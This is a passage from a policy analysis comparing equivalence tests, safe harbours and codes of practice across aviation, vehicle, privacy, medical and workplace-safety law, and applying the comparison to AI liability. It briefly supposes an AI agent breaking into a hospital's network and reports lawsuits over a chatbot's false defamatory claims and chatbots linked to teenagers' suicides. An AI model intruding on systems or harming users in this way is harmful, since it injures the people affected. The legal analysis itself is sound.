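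In 2017 the FAA went further and rewrote the small-aircraft rules around results. The new spin rule replaces the count of turns with a requirement that a single-engine aeroplane not meant for aerobatics must not tend to "inadvertently depart controlled flight". A manufacturer can show this by any method the FAA accepts, including technical standards from the industry body ASTM International. A company with a design like the SR20 therefore has less need to ask for an exception, but it has to persuade the FAA that its method is good enough to show that the design meets a vaguer goal. The guidance for the new rules also limits special conditions, the one-off requirements that the FAA writes for unusual designs, to cases where the general rules are inadequate.

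### Driverless cars without steering wheels

American manufacturers certify their own cars and don't need approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before a model goes on sale. A company whose car does not meet a federal standard can apply for a temporary exemption under section 30113 of the vehicle-safety statute. One of the four grounds is that the standard would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as compliant ones. An exemption on that ground lasts up to two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

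The federal standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a steering wheel and pedals conflicts with several of them. NHTSA has taken very different lengths of time to handle the resulting petitions.

| Company and vehicle | Applied | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Cruise AV | January 2018 | GM withdrew it in late 2020 | Nearly 3 years |
| Nuro, R2 delivery vehicle | October 2018 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 | About 16 months |
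| GM, Cruise Origin | February 2022 | GM withdrew it in 2024 | More than 2 years |
| Zoox robotaxi | August 2025 | NHTSA granted it on 31 July 2026 | 11 months |

Nuro's success is weaker evidence for the equivalence test than it looks, because NHTSA never had to find that the company's R2 was as safe overall as a compliant vehicle. The R2 was a small electric vehicle that carried groceries at up to 25 miles an hour, with nobody inside. NHTSA exempted it from rules on mirrors, windscreens and reversing cameras under the ground for low-emission vehicles, which only requires that the exemption not "unreasonably" lower safety. GM asked for a finding of equivalent overall safety for cars that would carry passengers at normal speeds, and gave up twice without getting an answer. Ford also withdrew a petition after a long delay, according to EVMagz.

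Amazon's Zoox appears to be the first company to pass the overall-safety test with a driverless passenger car. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026) dates Zoox's petition to 22 August 2025. NHTSA asked for public comments in March 2026 and granted the exemption in July. The car is partly exempt from eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and protecting occupants in a crash (NHTSA, 2026).

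Some of these standards are easy to compare. Wipers, for example, matter less in the Zoox because they protect the driver's view and it has no driver. But the standards on brakes and occupant protection matter just as much without a driver, and because the test concerns "overall" safety, a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. NHTSA must also compare the Zoox with a hypothetical vehicle that complies with every standard, and compliant vehicles range from small hatchbacks to large pickup trucks.

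The larger gap is that no federal standard covers how well a car drives. A robotaxi could match compliant cars on every item of equipment and still fail to detect a cyclist. NHTSA addressed this by attaching conditions to the exemption. It will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the driving system matures. Zoox must also file extra reports and use remote operators based in the United States, and the agency can withdraw the exemption over a serious safety problem, as Carscoops (2026) reports, citing Reuters. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also announces a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first driving standards. The agency has therefore granted equivalence before measuring the most important part of it, how well the car drives.

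Collecting that evidence will take a while. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet is only as safe as they are, its chance of no deaths in *m* hundred million miles is

e^(−1.09*m*)

which drops below 5 per cent at about 275 million miles. Suppose that Zoox built every car the exemption allows at the start of each year and that each drove 50,000 miles a year. The fleet would cover 125 million miles in the first year and 250 million in the second, so it would reach the target about seven months into the second year, if nobody died. Crashes that cause injuries are far more common and would give a useful answer sooner.

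NHTSA did have some experience with the vehicle before July 2026. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), submitted on 5 June 2025, sought a separate exemption to run a demonstration programme, and two months later the agency announced that it had granted the request. Shortly before applying, Zoox had recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas exposed a software fault. A small trial that finds this sort of fault is a sensible first stage for an equivalence test, since a regulator can learn from it before thousands of people use the product.

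A company can avoid the test by deciding that the standards do not apply to its vehicles. Zoox had claimed that its vehicles met all the standards, and NHTSA made the company withdraw that claim when granting it the demonstration exemption. In September 2026 the agency opened an investigation into whether Tesla had properly certified about 1,000 Cybercabs, which also lack steering wheels and pedals. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026), relaying Reuters, says that investigators are reviewing how Tesla concluded that certain standards did not cover a car designed to run without a driver. If Tesla is right, it needs neither an exemption from those standards nor a finding that its car is as safe as any other.

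The outcome of a similar dispute over driverless trucks depended on who bore the burden of proof. When a truck stops on a road, federal rules require the driver to put out warning triangles within 10 minutes. In 2023 Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024 because the request lacked the monitoring needed to ensure safety, but granted a five-year exemption to Aurora and similar companies in October 2026.

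Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that truckers told the agency a beacon may not work if the truck is on its side. The agency replied that triangles can fail too and that it had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often. That reply is reasonable if the critics must prove that beacons are worse, but if Aurora must prove that they are as good, the missing data should count against Aurora.

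### Privacy law in another country

Under EU law, companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that "adequate" meant "essentially equivalent" to protection within the EU. The case began when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected to Facebook sending his data to the United States.

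The challenged decision dated from 2000 and covered American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The arrangement was called Safe Harbor, but it is unrelated to the health-privacy list of the same name. The Court annulled the decision, mainly because the promises did not bind American intelligence agencies and Europeans had no real way to challenge those agencies in court. The Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which took effect in 2016. In a second case brought by Schrems, the CJEU (2020) annulled that too, because it did not ensure essentially equivalent protection. American surveillance was still not limited to what was strictly necessary, and the official appointed to hear Europeans' complaints was not an independent court.

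The Commission had expert staff, access to American officials and years to study the law. But it had also negotiated both arrangements and had strong economic reasons to approve them. No measurement could have shown early on whether the protections were equivalent. If one country requires a judge's approval before an agency collects data in bulk and another allows a judge to review the collection afterwards, no experiment can show whether the second rule protects people as well as the first.

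That example is one of the points disputed in the current case. The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, sued to annul it and lost in the EU's General Court on 3 September 2025. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out the four grounds of his appeal. He argues that the new American review court is not independent enough and that no proper law established it. He also argues that equivalent protection requires authorisation before bulk collection, and he objects that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. The Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026.

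The General Court judged American protection as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision, as Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC) explains in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025). The court left later changes to the Commission, which must keep monitoring and can suspend or repeal the decision. One such change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. That agency enforces companies' promises under the framework, and Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* (2026) notes that the European Commission's decision relied partly on independent oversight bodies.

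The board of European data-protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which more than 3,700 organisations now rely on. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that a Commission official described the matter as under "ongoing assessment" and expected no consequences for the framework.

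Companies that relied on the first arrangement faced light penalties when it ended. Regulators gave them three months to find another legal basis, and most did. Hamburg's data-protection authority checked 35 international companies and found three that had not switched within half a year, according to IAPP's *Hamburg DPA fines three companies for illegal data transfer to US*. It fined Adobe €8,000, the drinks company Punica €9,000 and Unilever €11,000 (Fortune, 2016). The legal maximum was €300,000, but the authority set lower fines because the companies had since fixed the problem.

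The second annulment was harder on companies, since regulators offered no general grace period and the next arrangement took three years. Most firms fell back on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission for sending data abroad. The Court allowed this only if the company checked whether the other country's law would undermine the contract, so each exporter in effect had to repeat the comparison that the Commission had twice got wrong. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under these clauses.

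TikTok lost a similar argument about China. It had given staff in China remote access to European data. In its own assessments, it acknowledged that Chinese law differed from EU law but concluded that Chinese authorities had no legal basis to demand data stored elsewhere. The Irish regulator disagreed and fined it €530 million in 2025, and Mondaq reports that the Irish High Court upheld the fine in June 2026. An AI developer would be in roughly TikTok's position if it had to prove its own measures equivalent, with no list of accepted measures to rely on and no regulator willing to say in advance whether its measures qualified.

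### What separated the better decisions from the worse ones

Expertise alone does not explain why some equivalence tests worked better than others. The FDA's engineers and doctors still cleared hip implants descended from failed devices, because the clearance route had them compare each implant with the previous device without going back to the first. The Commission's lawyers presumably understood American surveillance law about as well as anyone in Brussels. Expert decision-makers did best at the FAA, where the question was also narrow. An engineer who knows the purpose of a spin rule can judge a substitute for it far more reliably than anyone can judge "overall safety" or a foreign legal system.

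A measurable comparator helps in the same way, but only if someone has checked that it is worth matching. A laboratory could have accurately shown that a new metal hip wore about as well as an old one, but that result would have been of little use to patients. Programs that read medical scans are a better case because their answers can be checked against what doctors later found in patients, not only against an older program's answers.

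Feedback from failures seems to have mattered most in correcting mistakes. Aviation has independent crash investigators, and the FAA can order changes to every aircraft of a type. For the hip implants, early warnings came largely from national registries in Australia and Britain that recorded every repeat operation, and DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia months before it did so elsewhere. The United States had no comparable registry, so its regulators were poorly placed to notice that a comparison had gone wrong. Feedback must also reach the comparator, which can fail to happen under 510(k) because a device can still serve as a predicate after a voluntary recall.

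Data transfers have almost no feedback of this kind, because a person whose messages an intelligence agency reads normally never finds out. The corrections came from lawsuits instead. The first took effect 15 years after the Commission's decision, and it depended on Schrems's willingness to sue and on Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance.

Four regimes are too few to show which of the three features matters most, especially as the FAA's regime had all of them. The FAA's comparisons were also the narrowest, because it replaced one requirement at a time in an aircraft that met nearly all the others. An error about the spin rule therefore left the rules on engines, structure and fuel in place.

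## What courts do with proof that an approved practice was followed

Most American states have no AI safe harbour. If a model injures somebody there, a court will usually ask whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer can answer that it did what the rest of the industry does, or that it obeyed every law that applied. Shipowners, railways and doctors have given these answers for more than a century, and courts normally treat both as evidence that a jury may accept or reject.

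### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning of stronger winds the evening before. Neither master heard it, because the only radios on board were their own private sets, which weren't working. The barge owner sued the tug owner, who replied that few companies supplied radios to their tugs.

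Writing for a federal appeals court in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected the defence of common practice. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but held that an industry "never may set its own tests", because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device. The device in this case, a radio, was cheap and fairly reliable.

Lawyers cite the case for that principle, although Hand didn't need it to reach his decision. He found that the industry had no settled custom, since one company equipped its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews. He wrote that when some have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right. This narrower reasoning could be very useful to someone suing an AI developer, because under SB 53 a plaintiff can look up what each large developer's framework promises. Suppose two developers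 monitor their agents during training and a third does not. If the third's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the plaintiff can point to the monitoring at the other two.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge, Hand put reasonable care into a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss. Suppose that monitoring costs $2 million a year and would remove a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer without monitoring is careless even if none of its competitors has it. If the chance is only 0.2 per cent, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer can reasonably do without. Judges seldom give juries the formula, but it shows what a court has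 to estimate once it refuses to let custom decide. For a new kind of AI accident, *P* could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

### The short life of a judge-made rule

Judges can reduce this uncertainty by setting a rule themselves. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes tried this for railway crossings in 1927. A train travelling at least 60 miles an hour had killed Nathan Goodman in his truck at a crossing where a building blocked most of his view. His widow won before a jury, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment.

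In *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out of the vehicle. According to the official summary of the case, courts should set a clear standard of conduct where one can settle the question of care, instead of leaving it to a jury. The rule had severe effects because, in most states at the time, an injured person who had been at all careless could recover nothing. A driver who stayed in his seat would therefore lose however badly the railway had behaved.

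John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped his truck before a railroad crossing, then looked and listened. Parked box cars hid the main track. He heard no bell or whistle and drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts followed Holmes and ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, considered what would have happened if Pokora had got out of his truck to look for a train, as Holmes's rule required. If he had left the truck on the side track, a locomotive might have pushed the box cars into it. If he had left it at the kerb and walked to the main track and back, he would no longer have known whether a train was coming, because a train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds. Cardozo called getting out uncommon, probably futile and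 "sometimes even dangerous". The Court limited Holmes's rule and sent the case back for a jury to decide.

Cardozo objected to the rule that drivers must get out and look for a train, though not to every judge-made rule. Drivers had never behaved that way, so the rule had no experience behind it. An AI safety list can fail for the same reason. A duty to shut a model down at the first sign of a fault might look just as obvious, but the shutdown could injure patients if a hospital was relying on the model at the time.

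Correcting the rule took seven years and a second injured driver willing to appeal to the Supreme Court, even though many state courts had never accepted the rule.

### Why breaking a safety law proves more than obeying one

Illinois law required trains to sound a bell and a whistle before a crossing. Cardozo remarked that these signals "did not exhaust" the railway's duty if it knew that something on the track was blocking drivers' view. Courts generally take the same approach to safety statutes. Although breaking one often proves negligence, a defendant who obeyed one can usually still be found negligent.

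Most safety statutes set a minimum. When a driver breaks one, the legislature has already decided that the conduct is too dangerous, and many courts won't let a jury decide otherwise. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Cardozo, then a New York judge, held that driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required was negligence in itself. But a driver who keeps to a limit of 100 kilometres an hour in thick fog may still be careless, because the legislature did not have fog in mind when it set the limit.

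Courts limit the first half of this principle in two ways. First, the statute must have been meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. In the tug case, a federal law on ships' radios did not support the barge owner's claim, because it required transmitters for calling for help and the tugs lacked receivers for weather reports. Second, courts excuse some breaches. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), New York's highest court excused two people for walking on the wrong side of a road because traffic was much heavier on the correct side. Some states are more lenient and treat a breach only as evidence of negligence.

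SB 53 does not fit neatly into this scheme. A developer that breaks a promise in its published framework violates the act, so an injured person could argue that the violation proves negligence. The developer would reply that it wrote the promise itself and that only the attorney general can seek penalties. No court seems to have ruled on this. Keeping every promise in an undemanding framework would be weak evidence of care, because California never decided whether the promises were good enough.

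Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's behaviour, so a plaintiff may win by showing that the design was defective even if the manufacturer was careful. Breaking a product-safety regulation usually makes the product defective with respect to the risk the regulation covers, while compliance is again only evidence that it is not defective. Fryc notes that most states let the jury hear about industry practice, but a minority do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner*, an example of the minority approach, the Pennsylvania courts kept a jury from learning that a scaffold met federal and industry technical standards. The worry is that jurors will excuse a bad design because every manufacturer uses it.

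Federal approval can block a claim, but an equivalence finding gives much less protection. In *Lohr*, which concerned a pacemaker, the Supreme Court let the patient's claims proceed because the device had reached the market through the 510(k) equivalence route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that full premarket approval bars most such claims. A developer whose AI model passed an equivalence test could therefore sell the model and still have to defend its design in court, unless the legislature provided otherwise.

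### Maine's defence for doctors who followed guidelines

Following custom helps doctors in court more than it helps tug owners. Hall, a law professor at Wake Forest University, explains in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2025) that the agreed practice of a profession's competent members generally defines the care the law requires of them. AI developers probably cannot rely on this, because most American courts have refused to treat programmers as professionals in the same sense.

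A 1990 Maine law gave doctors an affirmative defence if they followed approved guidelines. The first bill would have made them immune. Doctors in four specialties picked about 20 guidelines, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations from January 1992. A patient could not use a guideline against a doctor unless the doctor had raised it first.

The purpose was to reduce defensive medicine, the tests doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. For example, emergency doctors often X-rayed the neck of anyone who arrived by ambulance after a car crash. Studies had shown that a conscious patient with no neck pain and no signs of nerve damage almost never has a broken neck. Under the guideline, a doctor could skip the X-ray for such a patient and have a defence if the patient sued.

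Most eligible doctors joined, from 58 per cent of anaesthetists to 90 per cent of obstetricians. Yet no doctor is known to have used the defence in court during the eight years it was available before Maine let the law expire. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) mentions a single claim in the first five years in which a doctor invoked a guideline, possibly before one of the state's panels that screen malpractice claims before trial.

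One reason was that the guidelines covered little of medical practice, with estimates ranging from 1 to 4 per cent. Defence lawyers had also been doubtful from the start, because they thought it impossible to write a guideline broad enough for the profession to accept and narrow enough to match the facts of a lawsuit. They preferred to show a jury a thoughtful doctor rather than one working through a checklist, and no lawyer wanted to be the first to test the statute.

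Poor data made it impossible to measure whether doctors ordered fewer tests, according to *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The state's main insurer, for example, kept claims records in six incompatible systems. The state's insurance bureau later found "no measurable effect" on claims, settlement costs or premiums, a finding cited in *Clinical Practice Guidelines as Legal Standards* by the Center for Justice & Democracy. The Center opposes limits on malpractice suits, but the finding is the bureau's. Florida's version, for caesarean births, also ended without any known use.

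Unlike Maine's guidelines, the NIST framework applies to almost any AI system, but it is so general that developers can rarely use it to decide whether to take a particular precaution. The lawyers' objection about broad and narrow guidelines therefore applies to it too.

### What a safe harbour would have changed in Oregon

Kachalia and colleagues tested the same idea on past malpractice claims in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014). They reviewed closed files from Oregon for 2002 to 2009 and checked whether a guideline applied to the treatment. They judged that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in 1 per cent of 266 claims.

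The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gave the project a grant. AHRQ's *Carilion Medical Center*, which summarises several such grants, gives a larger total of 907 claims, including 133 with an applicable guideline. The medical blog KevinMD (2014) puts the number of changed outcomes at three. That fits both totals, since three is 1.1 per cent of 266 and 0.3 per cent of 907. If patients could also have used the guidelines, doctors would probably have lost 14 claims that they won.

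Mello and Kachalia give two reasons for the small effect. Guidelines existed for only about 15 per cent of the situations in the claims, and doctors who had followed one usually won anyway. The second reason matters more for AI, because writing more guidelines would not change it. If juries already believe defendants who follow a respected document, a statute that protects those defendants will mostly help people who would have won without it, though it might let them win sooner and more cheaply. The Oregon reviewers thought 9.5 per cent of the claims would have ended faster.

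The safety results were more encouraging. About 5 per cent of the 907 claims would not have arisen if clinicians had followed the guidelines. Where doctors had departed from a guideline, the reviewers judged 63.1 per cent of the injuries avoidable, according to *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* in Becker's ASC Review. In a survey for the project, 82 per cent of the clinicians who answered said a safe harbour would make them follow guidelines more closely.

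Doctors' survey answers may not match what they do, but there is some evidence that doctors respond to changes in the legal test. *Reducing the Cost of Defensive Medicine*, a paper by the think tank Center for American Progress that supports guideline safe harbours, reports on states that began to judge doctors by national instead of local practice. Differences in certain medical practices between those states and the rest of the country shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. But this change applied to every doctor and every treatment, whereas Maine had only about 20 guidelines.

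The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law courts often follow, has since chosen something weaker than a safe harbour. Its new restatement of malpractice law, which members approved in 2024, allows a jury to find for a doctor because the doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline, but doesn't require it to. Hall gives the example of a doctor who tells a low-risk patient that she needs a mammogram only every two years, as a federal task force recommends. If the patient later sues over a late diagnosis, the doctor can get the case to a jury without hiring an expert on the proper care. The patient can't replace her own expert with a rival guideline that recommends yearly tests, because failing to follow one acceptable approach doesn't show that the doctor was careless.

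Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two lawyers for injured patients, object that this lets the medical profession write its own defence. Hall replies that patients can still use their own experts to challenge a guideline. He also discusses *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, in which a court refused to rely on a professional body's guidelines because the body had written them to protect its members in litigation. A plaintiff could make the same objection to an AI safety document written by developers, but would probably find it harder to make against one from NIST.

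### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Under a 1995 Michigan act, a drug company was not liable for an injury if the FDA had approved the drug and the company sold it with the approved label. The act made exceptions for companies that bribed officials or misled the FDA about something that would have changed its decision.

The second exception proved very narrow. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that a patient could not use it unless the FDA itself had found the deception. Another appeals court disagreed in a case about Rezulin, a diabetes drug that had damaged patients' livers. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left the disagreement unresolved.

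The immunity mattered most after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, when a trial showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims, but most Michigan patients could not share in it. In 2011 a state appeals court held that the immunity also stopped Michigan from recovering what its Medicaid programme had spent on Vioxx. Supporters had hoped that the act would help the state's drug industry, but in 2007 Pfizer announced that it would close its large research site in Ann Arbor.

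Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, effective February 2024. Manufacturers still have a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that they are not liable if the relevant part of the product met government safety standards.

Michigan's law affected far more cases than Maine's because nearly every prescription drug qualified and a judge could confirm FDA approval from public records. That certainty had a serious drawback when the FDA's information was incomplete, because the worst evidence about a drug may appear only after years of sales. The RISE Act would give AI developers a comparable immunity with less justification, since no agency would have tested the product.

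### What courts have decided about AI

Even without a statute, either side in a lawsuit could use the NIST framework as evidence, though the jury could still disagree with it. A developer could show that it had followed the framework's advice on testing and documentation. A plaintiff could use the same advice to show that the danger was well known and that a precaution existed. An expert for either side could cite the framework to explain what careful developers do.

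There appears to be no published decision in which an American court has relied on the NIST framework to decide whether an AI company took reasonable care. Fryc claims in his summary that courts "are already using" such frameworks to define reasonable care, but his notes don't support this. The two decisions he cites for the role of guidelines in negligence cases involve a school district and a cruise line, and the body of his article says only that courts "can" use the NIST framework.

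The closest case is probably *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. One was that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. OpenAI's argument from industry custom succeeded because it went unrebutted. Under Learned Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find a whole industry too lax, but a judge can't easily do so without evidence of a better precaution.

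*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the questions of duty and defect more directly. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the company's Character.AI service, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. The judge also held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed.

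Those rulings addressed whether the complaint described a valid claim. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones, before the court had decided whether Character Technologies was careless or its app was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, made similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025, alleging among other things that the company had rushed its safety testing. Seven more suits over ChatGPT followed in November. They allege both negligence and product defect, so a trial could show how much weight a company's safety policies carry as evidence. None had produced a verdict by early 2026.

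In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance software killed a woman and badly injured a man. The jury found that the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate. It assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone.

### Whether court decisions can keep up with AI

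People who prefer a reasonable-care standard to a list can point to the tug case. The court could ask whether tugs needed radios without waiting for a statute to be amended, and a company could not avoid the question by showing that radios weren't on an official list. A jury can consider a precaution that became available last month. The Supreme Court could also narrow a bad rule after seeing what happened to Pokora. Maine's guidelines had no built-in way to make such corrections, and some went out of date during the experiment.

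The adjustment can also start well before a verdict. In October 2025, while *Garcia* was still pending, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and parents were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause.

But courts learn only from the cases they get. The Tesla crash happened in April 2019, more than six years before the verdict, and a developer may replace a model several times in that time. *Garcia* settled before a jury could say what a careful chatbot company should have done. A settlement compensates the family and may frighten other companies, but they don't learn from it which precautions would have been enough.

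The evidence in AI cases is also harder to judge. In The T.J. Hooper, four other tows had sheltered from the same storm after hearing milder forecasts than the one the two masters missed. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts who faced the same decision. A court examining a training run may find that no other company has run a comparable model, and that the people who understand it best work for the defendant. Expert witnesses can provide some of the missing evidence if the plaintiff can afford them.

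These weaknesses are tolerable for injuries that happen often. Chatbot suits already involve enough families, companies and lawyers that some will probably reach a verdict, and each verdict will make the next easier to predict. A court could also apply the reasoning of the tug case after a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 addresses, but it would learn what care required from the catastrophe itself, too late to prevent it.

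## Listed practices with a route for alternatives

Draft C of the weight-security law was a compromise between a closed list and an open-ended test. A company can comply by following the list, or it can use an alternative, in which case it must show that the alternative works.

The burden of proof on a company that departs from the list determines how open such a law is to alternatives. The list is only advice if the company has nothing to prove, but a burden that no one can meet leaves the company no real alternative to the list. British and Australian workplace-safety laws assign this burden differently. The EU AI Act places it on developers of the most capable models who do not adhere to a code of practice.

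### Britain's approved codes of practice

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives employers broad duties, such as protecting workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". It also lets the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), approve codes of practice that explain how to meet those duties. Section 17 governs what happens in court when an employer has not followed a code.

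Suppose a code tells hotels to store hot water at 60°C to kill the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. A hotel keeps its water at 45°C to save energy and adds a disinfectant instead. A guest falls ill, and HSE prosecutes the hotel.

1. The low temperature is not an offence in itself, and it doesn't by itself make the hotel liable to the guest.
2. The prosecution shows that the code was in force at the time and that the passage on temperature is relevant to the duty the hotel allegedly broke.
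3. It proves that the water was below 60°C, for which a thermometer reading is enough.
4. The court must then take that part of the case as proved, unless it is satisfied that the hotel met its duty in some other way.

The hotel bears the burden of proving that the disinfectant was adequate, though English courts normally require a defendant in this position to show only that this is more likely than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the hotel loses, whereas in most criminal trials that much doubt would lead to an acquittal.

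The hotel has to prove that it met the duty in the act, not that its method is as safe as the code's. If the code recommends more than the duty requires, a somewhat weaker method can still pass.

The act also doesn't make following a code a defence. Instead, HSE gives an assurance in the introductions to its codes that people who follow them will be doing enough on the matters covered. HSE is unlikely to prosecute somebody for following its own advice, but a regulator's assurance is weaker than an immunity. The reversed burden applies only in criminal cases, so a sick guest who sues for compensation can't rely on it.

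Making a defendant prove anything in a criminal trial is controversial because it weakens the presumption of innocence. In 2002 the Court of Appeal upheld a related rule in the same act, under which an employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The court reasoned partly that an employer chooses to run a risky business and knows better than the prosecution what precautions it took. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer, which holds the access logs, the test results and often the only copy of the model.

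### Queensland's stricter test

Queensland reviewed its workplace-safety law after fatal accidents in 2016 at the Dreamworld theme park and on a building site at Eagle Farm racecourse. Since 1 July 2018, section 26A of Queensland's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* has required businesses either to comply with a code approved by a minister or to manage the risk differently, provided the result is "equivalent to or higher than the standard required under the code".

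Queensland courts therefore compare an alternative with the code, whereas British courts compare it with the underlying duty. A Queensland hotel using the same disinfectant would have to match the protection of water at 60°C. Most other duties in the Queensland act apply only so far as is reasonably practicable, which lets a court consider whether a precaution would cost far too much for the risk it removes. Section 26A has no such limit, so a business could do everything reasonably practicable and still break it.

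Breaching section 26A is an offence even if nobody was in danger. The maximum penalty for a company is 5,000 penalty units, which is more than A$800,000, and it triples if the breach exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury.

The section does not assign the burden of proof. Mallesons' *Reforms to NSW work health and safety laws*, a law firm's note on New South Wales's copy of section 26A, advises that a business must "demonstrate" that its alternative is good enough. That is sensible advice, because an inspector will ask, but the word "demonstrate" isn't in the Queensland section. A court could treat the alternative as an exception that the business must prove, or as one of two ways to meet a duty whose breach the prosecution must prove. In *Chugg v Pacific Dunlop* (1990), Australia's High Court considered a similar question under a Victorian safety law and held that the prosecution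 had to prove a safer measure was practicable.

If Queensland's courts took the same approach, our hotel would need a method as good as the code's, but the prosecution would have to prove that the method fell short. In Britain, the hotel could pass with a weaker method but would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

New South Wales adopted the Queensland rule, effective 1 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Australia NSW WHS Codes of Practice now legally binding on PCBUs* (2025) reports that 30 codes are in force there. Before the change, a code was evidence of what was reasonably practicable, although Mallesons' *NSW approved safety codes of practice are now mandatory* notes that the regulator, SafeWork NSW, regularly relied on codes to show that a business had done too little. SafeWork NSW now describes the codes as "minimum performance standards".

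That is a big change for documents that began as guidance. Australian codes generally use "must" for things the law already requires and "should" for recommended practice. It is easy to compare a disinfectant with a water temperature. But if a code says that a business should review its precautions regularly, it is hard to say what would be equivalent, or whether a business that skips the review has departed from the code at all. If an AI safety law made the NIST framework a binding benchmark, this difficulty would arise on almost every page of the framework.

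### How New Zealand's alternatives let in the rain

British and Australian courts usually judge an alternative to a listed practice after an accident or an inspection. New Zealand's building law had an approver judge it before building started. Approval in advance ought to be safer, but the approvers were weak and tens of thousands of homes leaked.

The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed rules on construction with a code of required results, in force from 1 January 1993. For example, walls had to keep out water that could damage the building. A builder could follow an official "acceptable solution", which counted as compliance, or propose an "alternative solution". Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the approver judged alternatives by comparing them with the approved documents and considering tests and expert advice. Local councils had been the only approvers, but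 the act let private certifiers compete with them.

The list was too short to meet demand. According to an opinion piece in the trade magazine Building Today, the original acceptable solution for exterior walls covered three types of cladding only nominally and didn't effectively cover windows. Its drafters assumed that architects would design anything more ambitious as an alternative. The route meant for exceptions therefore became the normal one for a large part of the market. An AI list written for chatbots would likewise make the alternative route normal for developers of agents that browse the web and run code.

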